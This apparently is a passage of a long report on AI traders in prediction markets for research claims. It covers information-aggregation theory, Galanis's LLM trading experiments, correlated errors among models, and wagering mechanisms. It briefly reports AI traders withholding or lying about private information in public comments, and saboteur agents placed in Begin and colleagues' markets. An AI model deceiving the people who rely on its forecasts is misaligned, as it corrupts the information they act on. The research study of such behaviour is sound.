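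### What carries over to research claims

Bots that keep linked prices consistent would work just as well on research claims. Commercial market makers would need a subsidy, because they profit from customers who overpay, and hardly anyone buys contracts on memory experiments for fun.

Slow settlement is a bigger difference. Money in five-minute Bitcoin contracts can be reinvested 288 times a day, while money bet on a replication may be tied up for two years. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in two years is worth only about $0.92 today. Nobody trading with real money would push the price higher, so even a certain outcome would look doubtful. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) considers paying interest on traders' positions. The human replication markets avoided the problem by giving people points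 they could not spend elsewhere, and an operator could do the same with AI traders.

The shortage of informed traders is harder to fix. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and explains that a price error can survive when few informed traders oppose it. Markets on replications have also been too optimistic, and few people are well informed about those claims either. The operator could use the money saved by having AI set opening prices to find informed traders. The 28 human markets paid roughly 200 dollars a claim in trading points. At that rate, 40,000 dollars would fund human markets on 200 of the 10,000 claims, and the operator could choose the claims where a wrong price would do the most damage.

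## Laboratory markets in which AI traders hold different private information

Recruiting informed traders helps only if trading combines what they know. Nobody can check this on a commercial exchange, because nobody has a record of what each trader knew. In a laboratory, the experimenter hands out the information, and so can calculate the price that someone with all of it would set and compare the market price with it. Economic theory predicts that the prices of some contracts will reach that level and that the prices of others may never move.

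### Two coins and a price that never moves

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. Ana sees only the first, Ben sees only the second, and a contract pays 1 if the coins match. Whether Ana sees heads or tails, there is a 50% chance that Ben's coin matches hers, so she values the contract at 0.50. Ben values it at 0.50 for the same reason. If the market opens at 0.50, neither trades. If it opens at 0.70, Ana pushes the price down to 0.50, but she would do that whichever way her coin landed, so Ben learns nothing about it. The price stays at 0.50, although Ana's and Ben's observations together are enough to work out exactly what the contract will pay.

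A contract that pays if both coins are heads works much better. Ana moves the price to 0 if she sees tails and to 0.50 if she sees heads. Ben can then work out what she saw, and he moves the price to the correct value.

In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) calls a contract "separable" if there is no combination of starting beliefs and price at which every trader, whatever they have seen, thinks the price is right while the contract's value is still uncertain. Ostrovsky proved that the price of a separable contract approaches its fully informed value in every equilibrium, even when traders try to hide what they know. For any other contract, this fails in some equilibrium under some starting beliefs. The proof assumes rational traders who share starting beliefs and can keep trading, and a market maker who expects to lose money, as an LMSR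 operator does.

Ostrovsky also gives a test for separability. A contract is separable if, for every possible price, each private signal can be given a number so that the traders' numbers always add up to a positive total when the price should rise and a negative total when it should fall. The matching-coins contract fails this test at a price of 0.50. The total must be positive when both coins are heads or both are tails, and negative when they differ. But the two matching cases together use each of the four signals' numbers once, and so do the two mismatches, so the same four numbers would have to add up to both a positive and a negative total.

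A contract that fails the test can still work in practice. If Ben's coin lands heads 60% of the time, Ana values the contract at 0.60 after seeing heads and at 0.40 after seeing tails. Ben can then infer from her trade what she saw.

An operator can also repair the market by adding a contract. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) describes a voter in Iowa who knows which way the state will go and an analyst in Washington who knows whether winning Iowa means winning the presidency. In a market on the presidency alone, both value the contract at 0.50 and the price never moves. If the operator adds a contract on Iowa, the voter trades it, the analyst sees its price change, and the price of the presidency contract moves to the right value.

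### Three AI traders and three facts

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models could pool private information by trading. The traders bet on whether a company's quarterly profits would exceed 1 million, which depended on whether sales in countries A, B and C had each passed a target. Each country had a 50% chance of passing its target. Three AI traders received private information about the countries, started with 1,000 pounds of play money each, and took turns trading with an LMSR market maker at b = 100.

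All four versions of the contract were separable, so rational traders should have reached the right price every time. The last column of the table shows the price after each trader's first turn if each of the three moves it to their own best estimate and expects the others to do the same.

| Version | Contract pays if | What happened | Rational prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two countries pass | All three passed | 0.75, 1, 1 |
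| Medium | All three pass | A and B passed, C missed | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
| Hard | All three pass | All three passed | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very hard | Exactly two pass | All three passed | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

In the first three versions, each trader knew the result for one country. In the very hard version, each knew the results for the other two traders' countries but not for their own, as in an old logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. The solution depends on noticing that the price did not move:

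1. Trader 1 sees that B and C passed. The contract pays only if A missed, so its value is 0.50. Everyone else can now rule out that B and C both missed, because trader 1 would then have set the price to 0.
2. Trader 2 sees that A and C passed and also stays at 0.50. If C had missed, trader 2 would have concluded that B passed, since B and C did not both miss. Exactly two countries would then have passed, and trader 2 would have set the price to 1.
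3. Trader 3 sees that A and B passed, and infers from trader 2's price that C passed too. All three passed, so the contract is worth 0.

Galanis ran the first 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Eight teams were three copies of one model, and four teams mixed models. Markets lasted three, six or nine turns, so each trader had one to three chances to trade. Galanis also varied the opening price (0.30, 0.50 or 0.70), whether traders could post public comments, and whether they were instructed to maximise profit on the current turn or over the whole market. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the traders what the earlier ones had shown, and 576 markets in April used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

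Galanis believes this is the first experiment on pooling information with AI agents in a prediction market, but *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (February 2026) reports a similar one, in which ten GPT-5.2 agents received private samples of the same random process. In its pilot runs, risk-averse agents rarely traded and put most of their money elsewhere, so the researchers removed them. A cautious AI trader may therefore keep its information private by not trading.

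### How close the prices came

In the next table, a price counts as right if it ended within 0.1 of the fully informed value and as badly wrong if it ended more than 0.9 away. The Brier scores are averages of figures Galanis reports for markets of different lengths.

| Version | Right, January | Right, April | Badly wrong, January | Badly wrong, April | Brier score, January | Brier score, April |
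|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The typical January market did well, with a median price of 0.91 on the correct outcome. But the average Brier score was 0.266, hardly better than the 0.274 of the opening prices and worse than the 0.25 from a constant price of 0.50. The April models solved the easier versions almost completely but still did worse than the constant price in the hard and very hard versions.

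In the very hard version, stronger models' errors were more often prices near 0.50. The share of markets that ended there rose from 37.6% in January to 66.0% in April, while the share with the right price stayed about the same. Galanis calls this "a benign failure for a trader and an unhelpful one" for people who read prices for information. A funder who sees 0.50 can't tell whether the traders know nothing or have failed to combine what they know.

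Some of the correct final prices were probably luck. Galanis prints part of the record of one easy market, in which trader 1 knew that A had passed and correctly put the contract's value at 0.75. Buying 110 contracts would have raised the price from 0.50 to that value. The trader bought 534, which raised it to 0.995, and wrote that this was "still below my true belief". The other two traders then bought 500 contracts each. The contract paid, so the final price was right, but the first purchase would have pushed the price almost to 1 even if neither B nor C had passed.

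The design makes such luck hard to detect because each version had only one set of facts. The contract always paid in the hard version and never in the very hard one, so a team that tended to buy "yes" would look skilled in the first and unskilled in the second. The weaker January teams drifted to about 0.75 in both. Randomly varying the facts within each version would distinguish a habit of buying "yes" from an ability to infer what others know.

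### Talking did not help

Letting traders post comments, which they could use to tell each other what they had seen, made no detectable difference to accuracy. Neither did running markets for longer or instructing traders to plan ahead. The opening price had little effect on average, and telling traders about earlier results did not help.

The traders had a reason to keep quiet, since each was trying to profit from private information. Their public comments averaged 40 words and their private notes 83.5. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's information, withheld it or lied about it. Markets lasted three, six or nine turns, and withholding and lying were less common on turns 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-turn markets, which did not end on turn 3 or 6. Traders 1 and 2 showed little or no increase in honesty on their own last turns, when telling the truth could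 not have reduced their profits. Galanis concludes that the models were not planning ahead.

The traders did not profit from secrecy. Three rational traders would have gained an average of 25 pounds each, but the January traders lost an average of 46 pounds. Only traders in third position made a profit on average. More capable models earned more, but less when the other traders were also capable.

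### Comparison with people

People also pool private information imperfectly. In an early laboratory study by Plott and Sunder (1988), cited by Galanis, markets of human traders combined their information in some settings, such as when there was a contract for every possible outcome, but not in others. Page and Siemroth (2021) analysed 664 experimental markets from five studies and found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of the private information.

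The hard versions resemble tests of how far people reason about one another's reasoning. Kneeland (2015) estimated that 93% of people were rational in the basic sense, but only 44% could carry the reasoning to a third level and 22% to a fourth. Weber (2001) found that people in a laboratory version of the hat puzzle followed the theory in the simplest case but did so much less often when it required more steps. Galanis concludes that AI traders reach about the same limit as people in this kind of reasoning, but no people traded in these markets, so the comparison is rough. All the models could describe the hat puzzle when asked, yet none seems to have recognised it in the market.

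### Dividing the evidence on a research claim

An operator could copy this design by giving each AI trader a different part of the evidence on a research claim. One trader could have the data, another the analysis code, a third the earlier literature and a fourth the authors' record in past replications. Whether trading would combine this evidence depends on how the pieces relate to one another.

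Suppose the four pieces are separate clues to whether the word-list claim will replicate. The literature trader finds evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is sound as if it isn't, which gives odds of 3 to 1. The odds from the data are 1 to 4, from the code 1 to 3, and from the authors' record 2 to 1. If the market opens at 0.50 and each trader multiplies the current odds by their own, the price goes to 0.75, 0.43, 0.20 and finally 0.33. A single forecaster who read everything and treated the clues as independent would also arrive at 0.33. The average of the four traders' separate estimates would be 0.47, which is too high because averaging doesn't add up the evidence from all four clues.

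Traders also have less reason to hide clues of this kind. Ostrovsky cites a result by Chen, Reeves and colleagues (2007) that, under the LMSR, trading honestly and immediately is an equilibrium if traders' signals are independent given the outcome. Galanis's traders held signals that were independent overall, and Ostrovsky cites work showing that honest trading is generally not an equilibrium in that case. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) also notes that traders' behavior depends crucially on the structure of their information.

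Real evidence may also work like the two coins. Suppose the data file labels the participants "group 1" and "group 2", and the code treats group 1 as the people who walked. The codebook, which only the data trader has, shows that group 1 sat still, so the published effect is backwards. Neither document looks suspicious alone. If the code and codebook match in 95% of studies, both traders put the chance of a match at 0.95 whatever their own document says, and the price of a contract on a match stays at 0.95. A single model with both documents could spot the error immediately.

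Chen and colleagues' remedy would be to add a contract on whether the code treats group 1 as the walkers, which the operator could settle within minutes by opening the file. But an operator who thinks of that question could just as well ask one model to compare the labels. Chen and colleagues also show that a market may need a prohibitive number of contracts to guarantee that it reveals everything, and that finding the smallest adequate set from a given list is computationally intractable in general.

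Letting traders look up each other's documents is simpler. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, study traders who can buy more information, and show that nearly all contracts come to pool information as its price falls, whatever the traders knew at the start. An AI trader can read a codebook for a few cents, so an operator who strictly separates the evidence creates a problem that cheap reading would remove. (Dividing the evidence among copies of one model might still be worthwhile if it made their errors differ.)

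### Why not just pool the information?

When the operator owns all the AI traders and all the evidence, there is a strong case for skipping the market. The operator can put all the evidence into one prompt, or ask each model for an honest report and combine the reports. The models then have no incentive to withhold information and don't have to infer facts from prices. A single model given all three facts would only have had to count to three, but Galanis did not test this.

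If each trader in the experiment had stated a correct estimate based on their own information, the average of the three estimates would have had a Brier score of 0.23 across the four versions. That is better than the January markets, which scored 0.27, but worse than the April markets, which scored 0.15. Most of the average's error comes from the hard version, where each trader would have estimated 0.25 for a contract that paid 1.

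Real evidence is much harder to combine than three facts. A single model may overlook one line among thousands in a paper's code, or judge the code leniently after reading that its authors are famous. Having models write separate reports and then having one model read them all might avoid both problems without a market. No published study appears to have compared these methods with a market on research claims.

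The incentive argument for a market is that the operator does not control everyone who has relevant information. A researcher who has seen three failed attempts to repeat a study may not report them to the operator for free, and a hospital may be unable to share patient records but willing to let its own AI trader bet on what they show. In a market, such participants make money if they are right and lose money if they are wrong, so the operator needn't decide in advance whom to trust.

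An operator could also reward each outside forecast separately for its accuracy, but would then pay repeatedly for the same information. Suppose twenty outsiders know the same fact, which correctly moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.80. At b = 100 dollars, scoring each forecast against the opening price would cost about 385 dollars on average. An LMSR market would pay about 19 dollars on average in total, because each trader earns money only for improving on the last price.

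Galanis cites evidence that such outsiders matter. Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) studied prediction markets outside the laboratory that used the LMSR. They found that informed traders were a small minority, but that markets with informed traders forecast better.

These arguments favour doing the two jobs separately. The operator would have one or more models read all the available evidence, open the market at their combined forecast, and publish the evidence with it. Outsiders may need that evidence to see how their own knowledge bears on the claim. For example, someone who remembers that group 1 sat still can correct the price only after learning that the code assumes the opposite.

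A bad opening forecast could distort prices for a long time, even in a market that attracts traders. Galanis cites a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later.

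## Laboratory markets in which AI traders make the same errors

Each of Galanis's traders had a fact the others lacked. On a typical research claim, the AI traders would all read the same paper, and many would run on the same model, so they would have little private information to combine. Averaging their opinions could still make the market more accurate if some of their mistakes cancel out. The gain depends on error correlation, the degree to which forecasters are wrong on the same claims and in the same direction.

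### What ten correlated forecasters are worth

Suppose each of N forecasters makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has the variance

σ²·(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/N. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally reliable:

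N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The statistician Leslie Kish published this formula in 1965 for surveys, where people from the same street tend to give similar answers.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 forecasters are worth | 1,000 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and stops there. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling for panels of AI judges.

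### Ten copies of one model in a market

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports on markets with ten AI traders, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The traders bet on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, choosing between the correct answer and one wrong answer. An automated market maker set prices using the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), with the liquidity parameter b set to 100.

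On each question, the traders took turns in random order for three rounds. A trader saw the current prices, picked an answer and stated its confidence c. If c was higher than the answer's price p, the software spent a share c − p of the trader's money, up to 95%, on that answer. Each trader started with 100 dollars and carried gains and losses over to the next question, so accurate traders could bet more later.

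The rule moves prices quickly. A trader with 100 dollars who is 95% confident in an answer priced at 0.50 spends 45 dollars and raises the price to 0.68. Two more copies with the same money and confidence raise it to 0.76 and then 0.80. In practice, the traders nearly always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, regardless of their accuracy.

On most questions, nearly all ten traders were right or nearly all ten were wrong, whereas independent errors would usually have left only a few wrong. Begin and colleagues report an error correlation of 0.70, which makes the ten traders equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Larger markets did no better, with accuracies of 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6% for 5, 10, 20 and 40 traders. One copy working alone got 70.2% right.

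The paper concludes that the market "fails to match" a single agent, which is a little too strong. Its headline accuracy for ten honest traders is 67.6%, but it reports the same figure for nine honest traders and one saboteur. Two other runs with ten honest traders gave 68.0% and 70.4%. All of these figures have margins of error of several points, so it is safer to conclude that ten copies did about as well as one.

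The 0.70 correlation needs a similar adjustment because it comes from honest traders in markets that also contained saboteurs. In all-honest markets, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.68. Copies of Llama that answered alone, without seeing a price, had a correlation of 0.59. So most of the agreement came from the model itself, and watching the price added little, if anything.

Begin and colleagues caution that the effective number is a convenient stand-in that they did not derive from how LMSR prices move. It reflects which traders were right and wrong, but a price also depends on who trades last, how much money each trader has and how boldly they bet. Accuracy stayed flat from 5 to 40 traders, which supports using the number this way.

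They also compared the market with a debate, in which the models read one another's arguments before answering. Debate was more accurate with nine honest agents and one saboteur (74.0% compared with 67.6%), but the market was more accurate with one honest agent and nine saboteurs (59.6% compared with 44.0%). The market was 77% accurate when saboteurs declined unpromising bets, but this result deserves less weight. The software made saboteurs skip a bet when the price of the true answer was already high, so it used the answer key to stop them from betting where the market was right.

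### The training step that Begin and colleagues blame

After a language model has learned from a huge body of text, developers use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate good example answers. Many then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers, one marked as better, and raises the probability that the model gives the better one. Begin and colleagues argue that DPO concentrates probability on the model's most likely answers, so that copies of the model keep giving the same ones.

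To test this, they compared published versions of the same models from before and after the DPO step. Two pairs came from Tulu 3, an openly documented family from the research institute AllenAI, and the third came from Princeton researchers.

| Model | Error correlation before DPO | After DPO | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
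| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The correlation rose every time. The Princeton increase is the largest but least reliable, because the model was close to guessing before DPO, and guesses are uncorrelated. A final round of reinforcement learning added only 0.03 to the smaller Tulu model's correlation.

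This is good evidence that DPO makes copies of one model more alike. But the correlation between copies largely measures how consistently a model answers. A model that always gives the same answer to a question has a correlation of 1 with its copies, however accurate it is. Consistency also depends on temperature. When Begin and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54, but accuracy barely changed.

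The paper's broader claim that markets become more uniform as models become "more aligned" requires DPO to make models from *different* developers resemble one another, which these comparisons do not test. A lower effective number also does not mean a worse market, since the step that made copies of the large Tulu model more alike also raised its accuracy by ten points.

### Why losses fail to correct a shared error

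Traders who make mistakes in a market are supposed to lose money. Suppose the right probability for the word-list claim is 0.30, but the twenty copies again all price it at 0.80. With b = 100, they lose about 50 on average by moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80. A specialist who knows better can expect to gain 58 by pushing the price down to 0.30. If this happens on claim after claim, the copies run out of money, the specialist gets richer, and prices come to reflect her opinion.

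The price is corrected only if traders who aren't copies have enough money to trade against the copies. Otherwise, it stays at 0.80 and the copies' losses go to the operator. Carrying wealth over from one question to the next, as Begin and colleagues did, doesn't help much either. It shifts influence from inaccurate traders to accurate ones, but the copies make the same errors, so they gain and lose money together.

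The correction also depends on claims being settled. In the example, each copy loses about 2.50 on average per settled claim. If 4% of claims settle, as SCORE planned, and the operator returns the stakes on the rest, copies that start with 100 each could misprice roughly 1,000 such claims before running out of money.

An LMSR operator loses money when trading improves on the opening price and makes money when trading makes the price worse. An operator who profits over many settled claims should therefore suspect that the traders share an error.

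### How often different models err together

Copies of one model are the extreme case of traders that make the same errors. A real market would contain several models from competing developers, and whether that reduces shared errors depends on how different the models are.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard run by Stanford, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some agreement is expected because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But agreement was higher for models from the same company, with the same architecture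 or of similar size, and pairs of accurate models agreed more even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those factors.

Accurate models agree more often because they are both right more often, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they match in this way on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their score is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure to account for the models' probabilities and which wrong answer they chose. It too finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

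*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied Kish's formula to nine leading models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. Human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. Reweighting the models' votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, and the best single model matched or beat the panel.

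Hard questions could produce such a correlation even if the models shared no flaw. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, and the correlation fell to 0.06. So the models shared more mistakes than human disagreement predicts, although human disagreement may not reflect how hard a question is for a model.

Forecasting studies report even higher numbers, but they are harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 settled Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so any two models' errors on a question include the same outcome. This can produce a high correlation even when the forecasts are unrelated. If two forecasters know nothing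 about a set of 50–50 events and each answers 0.5 plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. All three models also gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared mistake.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing the forecasts themselves. Seven models' probabilities for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. Six of the seven models were therefore nearly redundant, but this doesn't show that they were wrong, because seven excellent forecasters would also agree with one another.

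None of these studies used replications. The best guide for a research-claim market is probably the correlation of about 0.4 that Kohli found among leading models. Begin and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.40, among four small models from different developers on a different set of questions.

### Making the traders differ

#### Different models

Begin and colleagues recommend mixing model families because it lowered the correlation between traders most, from 0.68 between copies to 0.40 between families. They estimate that a mixture of Llama and Qwen, a Chinese open model, provides 2.2 or 2.3 effective forecasters, but they seem to assume that all ten traders come from different families. With five copies of each model, 20 of the 45 pairs of traders are copies of the same model, with a correlation of about 0.60. The average correlation is then 0.49, which gives about 1.9 effective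 forecasters.

Which models are combined matters more than how many. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, had five models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, then scored every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among them. The best team used a specially trained model twice and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 once each. Removing Grok 4, only the third most accurate model by itself, lowered the best possible team score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other.

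Aitchison and colleagues chose the teams using the same questions they scored them on and reported no confidence intervals, so the ranking of the models' contributions is more trustworthy than the size of the gains.

#### Different prompts and personas

An operator with only one model can give copies of it different roles. Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies roles such as sceptic, Bayesian and subject expert, and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference well within the margin of error. Running the copies at different temperatures lowered the correlation about as much, but accuracy was 66.0%.

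Making the traders less accurate is an easy way to lower the correlation between them. At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation between copies fell to 0.21 and the effective number rose to 3.4, but accuracy dropped to 61.9%. Ten traders who toss coins have an effective number of 10, though their forecasts carry no information. An operator should therefore judge a persona by the accuracy of the combined price, not by the effective number alone.

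#### Different information

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, compared different information with different models. In a wagering mechanism, each forecaster submits a probability and a stake, and the stakes serve as weights in the combined forecast. In their version, a forecaster with stake w receives

w × (own score − others' score − c·w),

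where "others' score" is the stake-weighted average score of everyone else and c is a constant that the operator sets. A forecaster earns the most by staking its expected advantage divided by 2c. With c = 0.5, a model that expects to beat the others by 0.10 should stake 0.10, and one that expects to do worse should stake nothing. Each model learned from past payouts when to stake more.

In one experiment, copies of a medical model answered questions about biomedical research, and one randomly chosen copy received the relevant abstract. In a second, four different models answered medical exam and general-knowledge questions without extra material. In a third, four different models answered the biomedical research questions, and one model received the relevant abstract.

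| Forecasters | Best single model | Plain average | Weighted by stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies, one with the abstract | 87.6% | 71.7% | 87.0% |
| Four different models, medical exam questions | 79.8% | 76.5% | 81.2% |
| Four different models, general knowledge | 87.2% | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Four different models, one with the abstract | – | 76.5% | 82.1% |

The abstract raised a copy's accuracy from 63.1% to 87.6%, while mixing different models, on other questions, gained little or nothing over the best of them. In a plain average, the uninformed copies outweighed the informed one, and accuracy fell to 66.2% with twelve copies. Stakes solved that problem by showing which copy to trust. But they raised the group's accuracy only to that of its best-informed member, so the operator would have done as well by giving the abstract to one model and using only its answer. As with Galanis's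 traders, having different information helps only when the operator can't pool it.

Having traders stake more when they are more confident, as in the rule Begin and colleagues used, can have the opposite effect. Luo and colleagues built a set of forecasting problems in which extra evidence often makes a well-informed forecaster less certain. On those problems, weighting four copies by confidence produced more than twice the error of a plain average. Suppose nine copies read only a published paper and put the chance of replication at 0.95, while a tenth also reads about a failed attempt and puts it at 0.60. At an opening price of 0.50, the confidence rule has each of the nine stake 45% of its money and the tenth 10%.

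One weakness of the wagering mechanism for research claims is that it pays forecasters only for doing better than one another, so if they all make the same mistake, none of them is penalized.

Splitting the evidence among agents can also prevent herding. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* found that agents that each received their own part of the evidence revised their forecasts more substantively than agents that all received the full evidence. Discussion made groups of different models more accurate, but not groups of copies. However, copies that read different studies will still share any reading habits, such as taking abstracts at face value.

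#### Different training

Aitchison and colleagues assembled a team that included gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that had been specially trained on forecasting questions with reinforcement learning. Adding it to a mixture of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained about 2.7 points, while mixing only those two gained at most 0.6.

Leaving out DPO would also make copies less alike, but it would lower the large Tulu model's accuracy by ten points. Training on replication outcomes looks more promising, although every developer would draw on much the same few thousand replications, so their traders might share a new set of errors. A trader that isn't a language model, such as a program that bets on the p-value forecast, would be easy to add, and persuasive writing would never affect its bets.

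### What a weaker trader costs

The traders that differ most from the leading models are often less accurate. For two forecasters, an exact identity gives the trade-off. If the weaker one gets a share w of the weight, the Brier score of the combined forecast is

(1 − w)·A + w·B − w(1 − w)·d²,

where A and B are the two forecasters' own Brier scores and d² is the average squared gap between their forecasts. With equal weights, the weaker forecaster improves on the stronger one alone if B − A is less than d²/2.

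Suppose a strong model scores 0.20. The operator can add either a second copy, whose forecasts typically differ from the first's by 0.08, or one of two other models, whose forecasts typically differ by 0.25.

| Added forecaster | Its own Brier score | Combined, equal weights | Best weight for it | Combined, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy | 0.20 | 0.198 | 50% | 0.198 |
| Different, slightly weaker | 0.22 | 0.194 | 34% | 0.193 |
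| Different, much weaker | 0.24 | 0.204 | 18% | 0.198 |

Adding the slightly weaker model helps more than adding a second copy of the strong one. Adding the much weaker model does harm if it gets equal weight, but helps as much as the copy if it gets less than a fifth of the total weight. Traders with more money have more influence on a market, so the operator should not give every trader the same budget.

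Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* with 70 AI forecasters and questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. They formed 1,121 pairs, leaving out the best model in each comparison group, and measured how often a pair could match that model. With a plain average of the two forecasts, 6% of pairs matched it, and with weights learned from earlier results, 28% did. Pairs outperformed both their members 96% of the time with learned weights and 66% of the time with a plain average. Adding a third model helped slightly, but adding a fourth and fifth did not.

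Two features of the test make the learned weights look better. The weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high. The random split could also put related questions about the same events into both the training and the test data. The weights were learned from at least 500 settled questions per group, whereas SCORE replicated only 274 claims. Until an operator has that many settled claims, it will have to guess the weights, and a small budget for an unproven but different trader is a reasonable guess.

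### Similar prices and wrong prices

Similar prices are not harmful in themselves. If a claim has an 80% chance of replicating on all the available evidence, every good trader should price it at 0.80. Adding random noise to make traders' prices differ would make the combined price worse, because the noise adds more to each trader's error than averaging removes. In the bot-only replication market, the similarity was harmful because prices stayed within a narrow range whether or not the claims replicated.

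Agreement among traders can also mislead readers when the price is right, if they treat it as independent confirmation. Suppose ten traders each estimate a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. If each had found separate evidence that strong, the combined odds would be over a million to one. If all ten read the same paper in the same way, the odds are still 4 to 1. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous answers. Publishing the number of trades beside a price would therefore mislead readers unless the operator counted copies of one model as one trader.

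Begin and colleagues suggest that exchanges monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider making traders disclose which model they run on. Disclosure works from the first day, but the effective number takes a long time to measure. If the measured correlation is 0.4 after 100 settled claims, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.56, so ten traders could be worth between 1.6 and 3.2 independent forecasters. The forecasts from the Center for Open Science contest could supply a first estimate for replications once the teams publish them. With 303 scored claims, the range would narrow to about 1.8 to 2.7.

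## A trial in which AI traders priced claims made by an AI researcher

In the research-claim markets described so far, people made the claims. When an AI system makes them, AI traders can repeat its mistakes as well as one another's. The only published test of this arrangement appears to be a small one that Shiro Takagi, who releases open-source tools for automated research, posted on a personal website in 2026. The project page, *Metascience Experiments*, describes the tools there as prototypes that "are not papers".

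### Five personas and 35 claims

The claims came from an autonomous research agent, a program that forms hypotheses, gathers evidence and states conclusions with little human supervision. In three runs in April 2026, it made 35 claims, all about automated research. One was that an earlier finding was statistically fragile because it was no longer significant after a correction for multiple testing. The agent kept each claim in a file with the evidence for and against it, a grade for each piece of evidence, the agent's confidence in the claim from 0 to 1, and a status of active, verified, parked or killed.

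In *Can LLM Prediction Markets Separate Novel Research from Noise?*, Takagi gave these files to five forecasters with different personas, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The Skeptic assumed that claims were exaggerated, and the Optimist gave them the benefit of the doubt. The Methodologist judged the quality of the evidence, and the Domain Expert relied on background knowledge of automated research. BaseRate started from a 60% chance that any claim was right and adjusted from there.

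Each of the five personas gave a probability that the claim would count as verified, and the average served as the "market" price. The personas did not trade, had no money to lose and saw no price to react to, and a more confident persona could not stake more than the others. The trial cost less than 50 cents.

Takagi could score only 17 of the 35 claims, because the rest had no clear outcome. The average forecast had a Brier score of 0.177, which Takagi calls "substantially better" than the 0.25 baseline.

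### A fairer baseline

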